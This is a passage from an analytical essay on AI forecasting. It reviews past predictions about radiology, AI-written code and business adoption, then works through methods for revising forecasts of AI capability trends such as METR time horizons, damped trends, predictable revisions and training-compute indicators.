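The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction about AI's ability from his advice to stop training people. The prediction about ability has held up rather well in tests. In 2017 the model CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and later products can detect hundreds of diseases. Mousa explains in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* why this did not make radiologists redundant.

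One reason is that the models do worse in ordinary hospitals. Their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital they were not trained on. Developers tend to leave blurred, dark and ambiguous images out of the training data, and most models look for a single condition in a single type of scan. A radiologist told Mousa that one model mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

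Regulation and liability matter too. To get US approval for software that reads scans without a doctor, a company must show that the software will reject any scan outside its competence, because an undetected fault could harm thousands of patients. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, pay only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Many malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses that software makes alone, and one calls its clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion".

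Radiologists also do much more than read scans. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that interpreting images took only 36% of their time. They spent the rest on work such as supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI takes over a share *s* of a job and leaves the rest unchanged, the most that each worker's output can grow is

$$\text{maximum speed-up} = \frac{1}{1-s}$$

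With *s* at 0.36, that is 1.56, so even software that read every scan perfectly and instantly would let a radiologist handle at most 56% more patients. Such software would still eliminate jobs if the number of scans stayed the same. But imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, when hospitals replaced film with digital images that were faster to read. A similar rise would keep all the radiologists busy. One of Mousa's readers objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans, which would make the 36% out of date and the limit higher.

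Demand has grown more modestly in recent years, but radiology caseloads still rose 25% between 2018 and early 2025, faster than the number of radiologists. The shortage is therefore poor evidence that AI is useless to radiologists, because AI may have let each one do more while the work grew even faster.

Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. The Decoder reports that he still thinks the general direction was right, with AI making radiologists more efficient and accurate. That is a fair account of the technology, but it does not justify his advice to stop training radiologists. Training one takes at least five years after medical school. If American hospitals had stopped in 2016, they would now lack about five years of graduates, or some 6,000 doctors at the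 2025 class size.

The advice depended on four things all happening. Suppose a forecaster in 2016 gave a 90% chance that software would beat radiologists on tests within ten years. If it did, they gave a 60% chance that it would hold up in ordinary hospitals, then a 30% chance that regulators and insurers would let it work alone, and then a 50% chance that hospitals would need fewer radiologists. The chance of all four is about 8%. These numbers are invented, but a forecaster could disagree with any of them and still conclude that confidence in the first step was a poor reason to close a training programme.

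In 2016, the history of mammogram software was already a good reason to expect a long gap between test results and hospital results. US regulators approved software to help read mammograms in 1998, after trials in which it improved doctors' accuracy. By 2010 doctors used it on about 74% of American mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms, clinics that adopted it did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. In another trial, specialists who used the software's prompts caught barely half of the cancers, while those without them caught 68%, apparently because the specialists using the software took a lack of prompts as reassurance.

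### How much code AI writes

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and said that in 12 months it "may" be writing essentially all of it, with programmers still deciding what the software should do. News reports tended to drop the "may". For example, a photo caption in Fore's *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (2025) reports him as saying that AI would be writing all code within a year.

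Amodei did not specify whose code he meant or which lines would count. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* used the most charitable interpretation, that he meant code at Anthropic. Seven months after the prediction, it estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic's engineers merged into the shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90%. If throwaway scripts were counted, the company-wide figure was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. Amodei had recently called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added "on many teams" when the interviewer asked again.

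| Whose code | Share written by AI | Date | Months after the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, merged code | About 50% | October 2025 | 7 |
| Anthropic, merged code | Over 80% | May 2026 | 14 |
| Google, new code | 50% | Autumn 2025 | About 7 |
| Google, new code | 75% | April 2026 | 13 |
| Many firms, production code | 26.9% | Early 2026 | About 11 |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the May figure and describes it as conservative, since some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. On the strict count, the prediction was at least eight months late at the company whose leader made it. Anthropic's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so a forecast of no change would have been far less accurate.

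Google's share was just over 25% in October 2024 (McKenna, 2024). It reached 50% about a year later and 75% about half a year after that (Google, 2026). Each step is 1.1 in log-odds, and so is the step from 75% to 90%, so at the later pace Google would have reached 90% around October 2026, some 19 months after the prediction.

The prediction was too early by months or years, depending on whose code is counted, and for the wider industry it was years. Lenz's *What percentage of code is written by AI in 2026?* cites an analysis of 4.2 million developers in which AI's share rose from 22% to 26.9% in one quarter. If the log-odds kept rising at that pace, the share would reach 90% in early 2029. One quarter is a weak basis for a trend, and the pace has probably increased since. On GitHub, where programmers share code, Amplifying (2026) found that 17.8% of a sample of recent public proposals to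 change code carried the mark of an AI agent on December 1. That is a minimum, because much AI-written code carries no mark.

This fits Todd's finding that what company leaders predicted for the next six months usually came true in six to 18 months. The rule works for Anthropic and roughly for Google, but would have been misleading for software companies in general. Leaders see new tools first, work with the people keenest to use them, and have a commercial interest in sounding optimistic. A sensible correction is to push the predicted date back moderately for the leader's own company and much further for everyone else.

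Other leaders worded their predictions more cautiously. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in April 2025 that AI would do "maybe half the development" on one project within a year, according to Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025). Meta has since set a 2026 target for 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than three-quarters of the code they submit, so Zuckerberg was probably about right, but his prediction is hard to check because the project was unnamed. Some leaders' optimistic forecasts have also been useful. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics, in a July 2025 forecast that the critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

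Even a correct prediction about code can mislead people about jobs. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei called 90% of lines of code "a very weak criterion" and complained that people had taken him to mean companies would need 90% fewer engineers. Redwood Research guessed that AI writing 90% of Anthropic's code would less than double its engineers' productivity, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Engineers also face the same limit on speed-ups as radiologists. Anthropic reports that checking code has become a bottleneck now that writing it is so fast.

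In 2023 Amodei told Patel that in three years people would find it hard to distinguish an AI from an educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel thinks that prediction came true, but he had assumed too quickly that such a system would also automate large parts of white-collar work.

### AI in ordinary businesses

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). More than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that in the third quarter, 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported some effect from AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

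These figures measure different things, and quoting only one can make adoption look nearly complete or barely begun. A business counts as a user whether one employee tries a chatbot or the whole firm depends on it. Todd reports a narrower measure, the share of work tasks that people do with AI's help. Most LEAP forecasters expected this share to be 4% by the end of 2025, but it was 5.7%. So forecasters who started from measured adoption and looked only a few months ahead were too cautious, while famous predictions about whole occupations were failing. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

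Amodei's best-known prediction about jobs is still open. He warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, which is almost impossible to score because he said only that it "could" happen. He has since said that AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing useful products, and both from getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Fast progress in methods does not make the later stages equally fast. Where errors are dangerous, companies have to prove that a product is reliable. Elsewhere, firms have to reorganise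 their work. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors, and the large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned whole factories.

Radiology is a nearly ideal example for this view. Robotaxis fit it fairly well, and the low share of daily AI users fits too. Green hydrogen and carbon capture, which forecasters in the 2022 tournament also expected too early, show again that building and financing things takes time.

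Amodei replies that AI's spread is "not instant, not slow". He told Patel that large companies adopt coding tools many months later than start-ups do, because lawyers and security staff have to approve the tools, executives have to justify the cost, and someone has to roll them out to thousands of developers. But those delays last months, and he pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year. AI's share of new code at Google rose from a quarter to three-quarters in 18 months, which is very hard to reconcile with adoption taking decades.

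Coding is an unusually favourable case, though. Programmers can test AI's work before they use it, need no licence to adopt a tool, and often build such tools themselves. Content moderation has some of the same advantages. According to Mousa, machines make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram, where a mistake is usually easy to reverse. Neither field is a good guide to medicine, nor is radiology a good guide to unregulated office work.

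Revenue does not settle the argument either, because it is still small compared with the economy. Patel puts the world's wages at more than $50 trillion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined $100 billion in July was about 0.2% of that. Reaching 10% would take less than four years if revenue tripled every year, and nearly ten if it grew by half. Both sides can accept today's figure and disagree entirely about the 2030s. (AI might also replace far more in wages than it costs, which would make revenue an underestimate of its effect.)

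Patel doubts slow adoption explains much. He argues that companies go to great trouble to hire people, and that a capable AI should be easier to bring in because it can read a firm's files in minutes and a company can copy one that works. If firms still hire people, the AI probably lacks something, which Patel suggests is the ability to learn on the job over several months. Amodei thinks both obstacles are real.

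The distinction matters for forecasts because the two kinds of delay end differently. The next model can supply a missing ability, as Litt found in mathematics, and adoption might then speed up abruptly, whereas a payment rule or an insurance exclusion stays until somebody changes it. Radiology faces both kinds of delay. A better model might work equally well in every hospital, but Medicare would still require a doctor to do the final reading.

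## How to revise a forecast when the rate of change is changing

When new evidence shows that a forecast is going wrong, the forecaster has to work out whether to change the starting value, the growth rate or the measure itself. Six steps cover most cases:

1. Refresh the starting value, using the best system that exists now.
2. Calculate how far that change alone moves the forecast (the level revision), and only then ask whether growth has also sped up or slowed down (the rate revision).
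3. Weigh the long-run trend against the recent one.
4. Widen the interval to allow for errors in both the level and the rate.
5. Check that the indicator still tracks what matters.
6. Fix in advance the dates and events that will trigger the next review.

Even the first step takes care. METR warns that its chart of time horizons is not a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. The historical figures also need updating, because METR (2026) re-estimated older models' time horizons when it changed its tasks in January.

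### One measurement, worked through

Ajeya Cotra's forecast of the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 makes a good example, because a single new measurement overturned it. The numbers below simplify the case. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of about 5 hours, and roughly 13.5 months remained. Suppose a forecaster thought that doubling every seven months and doubling every four months were equally likely. The two projections for the end of the year are

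$$5 \times 2^{13.5/7} \approx 19 \text{ hours} \qquad\qquad 5 \times 2^{13.5/4} \approx 52 \text{ hours}$$

Averaging them on a log scale, which suits a quantity that grows by multiplication, gives 31 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out 2.5 months later, with a measured time horizon of 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours). The seven-month trend had predicted 6.4 hours by then, and the four-month trend 7.7. The measurement was well above both, but it is only weak evidence for the faster trend because the two predictions were so close.

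To calculate how slightly, assume that the error is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the measurement has a normal error. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is ln(66/5.3)/3.92, or 0.64. The measurement is then more likely under the four-month trend than under the seven-month trend by a factor of

$$\exp\left(\frac{\left(\ln\frac{12}{6.4}\right)^2 - \left(\ln\frac{12}{7.7}\right)^2}{2 \times 0.64^2}\right) \approx 1.27$$

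Starting from even odds, the probability of the four-month trend rises to 1.27/2.27, or about 56%.

Other reasonable assumptions give similar answers. The interval extends further above 12 hours than below it, even on a log scale, and using its midpoint, 18.7 hours, as the measurement gives a probability of 61%. Uncertainty about the starting value has the opposite effect. METR's original interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and in METR (2026) a researcher admitted not knowing whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. If the errors for the two models were independent, the probability would rise only to 53%, but they probably are not, since both models attempted many of the same tasks.

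The new starting value matters far more. With 11 months left, 12 hours grows to about 36 hours on the slower trend and 81 on the faster one. The table shows the two kinds of revision separately.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19 hours | 52 hours | 31 hours |
| Rate revision only | 19 hours | 52 hours | 33 hours |
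| Level revision only | 36 hours | 81 hours | 54 hours |
| Both | 36 hours | 81 hours | 56 hours |

On a log scale, more than nine-tenths of the revision comes from the change in level rather than in growth rate. A forecaster who took the jump as the new growth rate would have reached a very different forecast of about 565 hours, because going from 5 hours to 12 in 2.5 months is a doubling every two months, and that pace would have continued for 11 more months.

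The interval should also get wider. Errors in measuring the current level and the disagreement between the two trends are both easy to include. Adding their variances gives a standard deviation of about 0.76 in logs, which makes the central 60% range roughly 30 to 107 hours, compared with Cotra's 15 to 40. This range is still a little narrow because it leaves out random variation in progress. Most of the uncertainty here comes from the current level, so a better measurement of it would have been more useful than a better theory of the trend. At forecast horizons beyond about 17 months, the choice of trend becomes the larger source of uncertainty.

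### Discounting a noisy measurement

Restarting from 12 hours is risky because METR's own analysis shows that the figure depends heavily on a few tasks. In March, METR (2026) reported that Opus 4.6's time horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when it excluded publicly available tasks. Nearly all of the difference of almost five hours came from a few machine-learning problems, including one that Opus 4.6 always solved and Opus 4.5 never had. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the high scores were probably legitimate, so the larger figure is not simply a mistake.

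The figure had already changed once. METR first published 14.5 hours, with an interval of 6 to 98, as Aigazine reported. On March 3 it corrected a statistical error that had made the fitted curves too shallow, and the estimate fell to about 12. Each figure leads to a different forecast:

| Time horizon used for Opus 4.6 | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Average, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
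| 7.2 hours (private tasks only) | 21 hours | 48 hours | 32 hours |
| 9.2 hours (partly discounted) | 27 hours | 62 hours | 41 hours |
| 12 hours (corrected figure) | 36 hours | 81 hours | 54 hours |
| 14.5 hours (first published) | 43 hours | 98 hours | 65 hours |

On the private tasks alone, the forecast barely moves from its original 31 hours.

A forecaster can avoid choosing a single figure by combining the measurement with what the trend had predicted. The weight on the measurement should be

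$$w = \frac{V_{\text{trend}}}{V_{\text{trend}} + V_{\text{measurement}}}$$

where each *V* is the variance of the error in that estimate, in logs. The two trends had predicted about 7 hours on average. If the forecaster considers that prediction as uncertain as the measurement, *w* is one half and the new starting value is 9.2 hours, as in the second row of the table. The level revision is then about half as large, but it is still most of the change.

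Another reason to start below 12 hours was METR's finding that most reasonable alternatives to its method lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models. For example, Opus 4.6 failed a few very short tasks. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the fitted curve became steeper, so the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the model's record had improved.

METR's November result of about a working week could be for either the 50% or the 80% success rate, so it is unclear which starting value gave the best forecast. The partly discounted forecast was very close if the result is for 50%, but even the forecast from 14.5 hours was probably too low if it is for 80%.

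### How much history to use

Weighing the long-run trend against the recent one means deciding how far back to look. Economists have studied this problem for decades because their models often fail after a structural break. In *Forecasting Economic Time Series* (1998), Michael Clements and David Hendry traced much of this failure to shifts in the average level or trend of a series. A model fitted to the years before a shift keeps erring in the same direction. One remedy is intercept correction, which adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. Restarting from 12 hours is an intercept correction. The method adjusts to a real shift immediately, but if the latest error was only noise, it adds that noise to the next forecast.

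A forecaster could instead discard all data from before the break. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann (2007), in *Selection of estimation window in the presence of breaks*, showed that keeping some of the older data can give better forecasts. The older data bias the estimate because they reflect the old rate, but they also make it less noisy.

A simple case shows how to balance the two. Suppose that the old growth rate is known exactly, that the true rate has risen by *Δ*, and that the estimate of the new rate has a standard error of *s*. The weight on the old rate that gives the smallest average squared error is

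$$w_{\text{old}} = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \Delta^2}$$

If the standard error is as large as the change in the rate, the best forecast is halfway between the old and new rates. If the standard error is half the change, the old rate should get a fifth of the weight. METR's long-run trend was about 1.9 doublings a year, and its trend since 2023 was 2.8. Giving the long-run trend a fifth of the weight produces 2.6 doublings a year, or one every 4.6 months. *Δ* is also uncertain. People tend to notice a recent stretch because it looks unusual, so the apparent change is too large on average. The old rate should therefore get somewhat more weight than the formula gives it.

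In 2025, Todd often forecast a rate of progress between the older trend and the faster one since 2024, because it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. This made his forecasts too low. For example, he expected AI to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, by the end of 2026, but it reached 53% by the end of 2025. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt similarly forecast a doubling time of 170 days, almost exactly midway on a log scale between the 135 days of 2025 and the historical 210. By November 2026 the doubling time was about 110 days, according to Faisal.

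Splitting the difference was a reasonable response to a few months of fast progress, but the weights should have changed as more data arrived. Todd says he had stopped doing it by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. One was for an 80% time horizon of 6 hours at the end of 2026, which is about what METR's faster trend implied and roughly twice the medians of the expert panel he was on.

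By April 2026 there was fairly strong evidence of a break in the trend. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each data series and tested how well they predicted the later part, mainly over the following six months. On three of four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. On that measure, models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and the data begin about a year before reasoning models appeared.

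The date and size of the break are less certain. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the break to April 2024 on its own capabilities index, with a 90% speed-up, and to October 2024 on METR's time horizons, with a 40% speed-up. Several steadily accelerating curves also predicted the later data well, so a forecaster could be confident that progress had sped up without knowing whether it was still speeding up. METR found that Anthropic's progress accelerated again after October 2025, which may indicate a second break. If so, only about a year of data reflects the current rate.

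### Damped trends

Many forecasters assume that a recent trend will gradually fade. The standard method comes from Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting trends in time series*. If *L* is the current level and *b* is the latest change per period, their forecast for *h* periods ahead is

$$\hat{y}_h = L + (\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)\,b$$

When *φ* is 1, the trend continues unchanged. When *φ* is between 0 and 1, each period adds less than the one before, and when *φ* is 0, the formula gives a no-change forecast. Gardner and McKenzie tried the method on 1,001 data series, many of them from business and economics. It was more accurate than extending a straight line, especially over long horizons.

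This is good evidence for damping by default in ordinary business forecasting, where an unusually fast trend is often temporary, but weaker evidence for damping forecasts of a technology that has been speeding up. The next table starts from a time horizon of 12 hours, doubling every four months, and applies different monthly values of *φ* to its logarithm.

| Monthly *φ* | Time horizon after 11 months |
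|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35 hours |
| 0.95 | 50 hours |
| 1 | 81 hours |
| 1.05 | 159 hours |

A *φ* of 0.90 has the same effect over 11 months as replacing the four-month doubling time with a seven-month one. It also caps time horizons at about 57 hours. Few people who trim a trend by 10% a month would intend that, so damping can impose a ceiling that the forecaster has no evidence for.

The case for damping is much stronger when a forecaster can name what will slow growth, as *METR Time Horizons* did by pointing to the limits on computing budgets for reinforcement learning. A forecaster who has no such reason and has recently seen growth speed up should give some weight to values of *φ* above 1 as well as below it.

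### Revisions that a forecaster can see coming

A probability forecast should equal the average of what the forecaster expects it to be after the next piece of evidence:

$$f_{\text{today}} = E\left[f_{\text{tomorrow}}\right]$$

Suppose someone gives a milestone a 20% chance. They think there is a 75% chance that the next model will make them raise this to 30%, and a 25% chance that it will leave them at 20%. The weighted average is 27.5%, so they should say 27.5% now. If they wait for the model, they will be publishing a number they already consider too low.

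The sizes of the possible changes matter as well as their likely direction. Suppose a forecaster whose current estimate is 20% sees a 75% chance of it rising to 24% and a 25% chance of it falling to 8%. They will probably revise upwards, but they should leave the forecast alone for now because the average of the two outcomes is exactly 20%. A forecaster who expects to revise upwards and can't think of any result that would move them a long way down should raise the forecast immediately.

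This applies to forecasts of record scores, since a record can rise but not fall. In May 2026, forecasters knew that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 existed and that METR had not measured them, so they could already allow for a higher record.

Repeated errors in the same direction suggest that the forecaster has been failing to make revisions that were predictable. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, and the errors were independent, five in a row would all be too low only one time in 32. Errors are rarely independent, though, so a run of them across different years and several model generations is stronger evidence than a run within one survey.

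The pattern of the errors can also reveal their cause. For forecasts of the same quantity made over different horizons *h*, a forecaster can fit

$$\ln\frac{\text{actual}}{\text{forecast}} = a + b\,h$$

A positive *a* with *b* near zero means that the starting values were too low. A positive *b* means that the growth rates were too low. In this invented example, the numbers are the factors by which forecasts fell short:

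| Forecast horizon | Starting value too low | Growth rate too low |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 24 months | 1.4 | 2.0 |

The 12-month forecasts alone are not enough to tell the two faults apart. The IEA's solar projections match the right-hand column, because their errors grew with the forecast horizon even though the agency updated its starting value every year. If the forecast growth rate is still too low after each correction, growth is probably still accelerating. Once forecasters know the cause, they should correct it directly instead of scaling up every new forecast.

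### How often to revise, and how far

The best evidence on the habits of accurate forecasters comes from a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov et al., 2020) analysed more than 400,000 of its predictions on almost 500 questions. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates, while weaker forecasters tended to restate their first judgement or to make rare, large changes.

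Checking often is good advice for AI too, but small updates are less suitable. Geopolitical news often arrives in many minor pieces, while much of the news about AI arrives with a few major models. Someone who moves their forecast two percentage points after each model, whatever it can do, is underreacting. The tournament results also do not prove that small steps cause accuracy, since someone whose first forecast is good needs fewer large corrections.

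Greenblatt's forecasts illustrate the opposite danger. At the start of 2025 he gave about a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. He thought time horizons might reach eight hours by the summer. When GPT-5 came out in August, its time horizon was a little over two hours, and he lowered his estimate to about 15%. Progress in 2025 had been faster than the historical rate, but he still lowered the estimate because the data also fitted a one-off jump followed by ordinary growth. One reader asked whether this put too much weight on a single model, which OpenAI may have designed to be cheap to run.

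By March 2026 Greenblatt had raised the chance for the same date to just under 30%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives his reasons. Several models in a row had beaten his expectations. In his own tests, AI had also completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each of two software projects whose results were easy to check. He made a level revision, raising his estimate of time horizons on such work from about four times those on METR's tasks to 20 times. He also made a rate revision, from expecting slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 to expecting faster progress.

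In hindsight the August cut looks too large, though not foolish. Moving from 25% to 15% requires evidence that is about 1.9 times as likely if automation comes after the deadline as if it comes before. One disappointing model is rather weak evidence for a cut of that size. In March, Greenblatt had several models and his own experiments as evidence, yet he described his guesses as unstable and moved them somewhat later again after a week's thought.

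*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, 2021) develops a rough statistical test for overreaction. If forecasts follow the rule about predictable revisions, then on average the sum of the squared changes in a probability *p* equals the fall in *p*(1 − *p*), a measure of uncertainty. Taking the March figure as 28%, Greenblatt's two changes give 0.10² + 0.13², or about 0.027, while *p*(1 − *p*) rose slightly, from 0.19 to 0.20. He moved back and forth without becoming more certain, which is consistent with overreaction. But two changes are far too few to show that he overreacted, since a careful forecaster will sometimes get misleading evidence. The test is useful for someone with dozens of forecasts on record.

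Most members of LEAP, the expert panel, changed their forecasts much less. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them how much AI would affect society by 2040. They answered on the statistician Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale". Level 7 on the scale is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture.

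| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Small changes may be reasonable here. The question concerns a date 14 years away, and nine months of faster progress in software and mathematics may be weak evidence about AI's effect on society by then. An increase of 0.20 is also larger than it sounds, because it is equivalent to moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level.

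The individual answers are more worrying. About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by that much. So about two in five of those who moved more than a point came to expect less of AI, during months when models were mostly beating the panel's shorter-term forecasts. Some may have had good reasons, but others were probably just answering a vague question inconsistently. Showing people their previous answer and asking what had changed would help to separate the two groups.

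### When the indicator stops working

An indicator can fail without any visible break in its own trend. Forecasters and lawmakers have often used the number of operations in a model's training as a guide to its abilities, and 10²⁶ operations became a common threshold for regulation. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the figure to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), says that according to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, some of these models had advanced the frontier, and outsiders had generally overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used.

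Companies usually keep the numbers secret, so forecasters who relied on this indicator had to estimate its current value, and their estimates were too high. The indicator's relationship with ability had also changed, because much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. Suppose training a model to have a certain ability takes 10²⁷ operations with today's methods, and the methods become three times as efficient each year. After two years the same ability takes about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, and after three it takes less than 4 × 10²⁵. A forecaster who expected the ability to arrive with the first training run of 10²⁷ operations would therefore predict it too late.

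The statement covers most, but not all, of the year's models, and a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that the most powerful ones may well have used more. The total includes the later stages of training, so Anthropic did not get under 10²⁶ by leaving those out. McCandlish still considers computing power an important basis for AI research, but he wants regulators to also look at models' abilities and the speed of AI research. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations. That will catch more models, but it will also go out of date if algorithms keep improving.

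Replacing one indicator with another may only introduce a different weakness. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning. Developers can therefore make a model much better at science or programming without changing its loss. It is safer to follow several indicators with different weaknesses and to check at each review whether they still rise together.

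The same check applies to time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic charts alongside any time horizon, such as a plot of how difficult tasks are for AI against how long they are. A forecast that starts from 12 hours avoids the range below 30 minutes, where extra length adds little difficulty. But it soon extends past the longest tasks in the set, where nobody has tested the relationship between length and difficulty.

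### Fixing dates and triggers in advance

Without a schedule, people tend to review a forecast when the news is dramatic. The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, tentatively plans to update its forecasts every quarter. Sarma and colleagues argue that yearly assessments would be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. They recommend also choosing concrete events that force a review, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself or substantially automating more than half of AI research.

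Triggers, like forecasts, need resolution criteria that specify the test, the success rate and the organisation whose result will count. In March 2026, Redwood Research estimated that AI already had a 50% time horizon of at least a month on software tasks that are easy to check and require no new ideas. METR's estimate for its own, more varied tasks was 12 hours. The trigger about projects of several weeks had therefore already been met or was still far off, depending on which tasks counted.

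A trigger also has to allow for noise. Suppose the forecaster in the worked example had decided to review the growth rate if a new record was above the path leading to 40 hours, the top of Cotra's 60% range. That path passes through about 7.4 hours in February, so the 12-hour result would have triggered a review. But with an error as large as METR's, a model exactly on the path would have had a 22% chance of being measured at 12 hours or more. Requiring two records in a row above the path would prevent many false alarms, but here it would have delayed the review until May 8, when METR published a figure of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and the path had reached about 12.

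The forecaster could have calculated in November how informative the first measurement would be. With the same measurement error, a single result after 2.5 months would have had to be about 150 hours to raise the probability of the four-month trend from 50% to 80%. No plausible result could have settled the growth rate that early, because the two trends diverge by only about 8% a month and would take some 17 months to differ by two standard deviations of a single measurement. It therefore makes sense to review the level after every new leading model, but to reconsider the rate only after several new measurements or separate evidence about what is driving progress.
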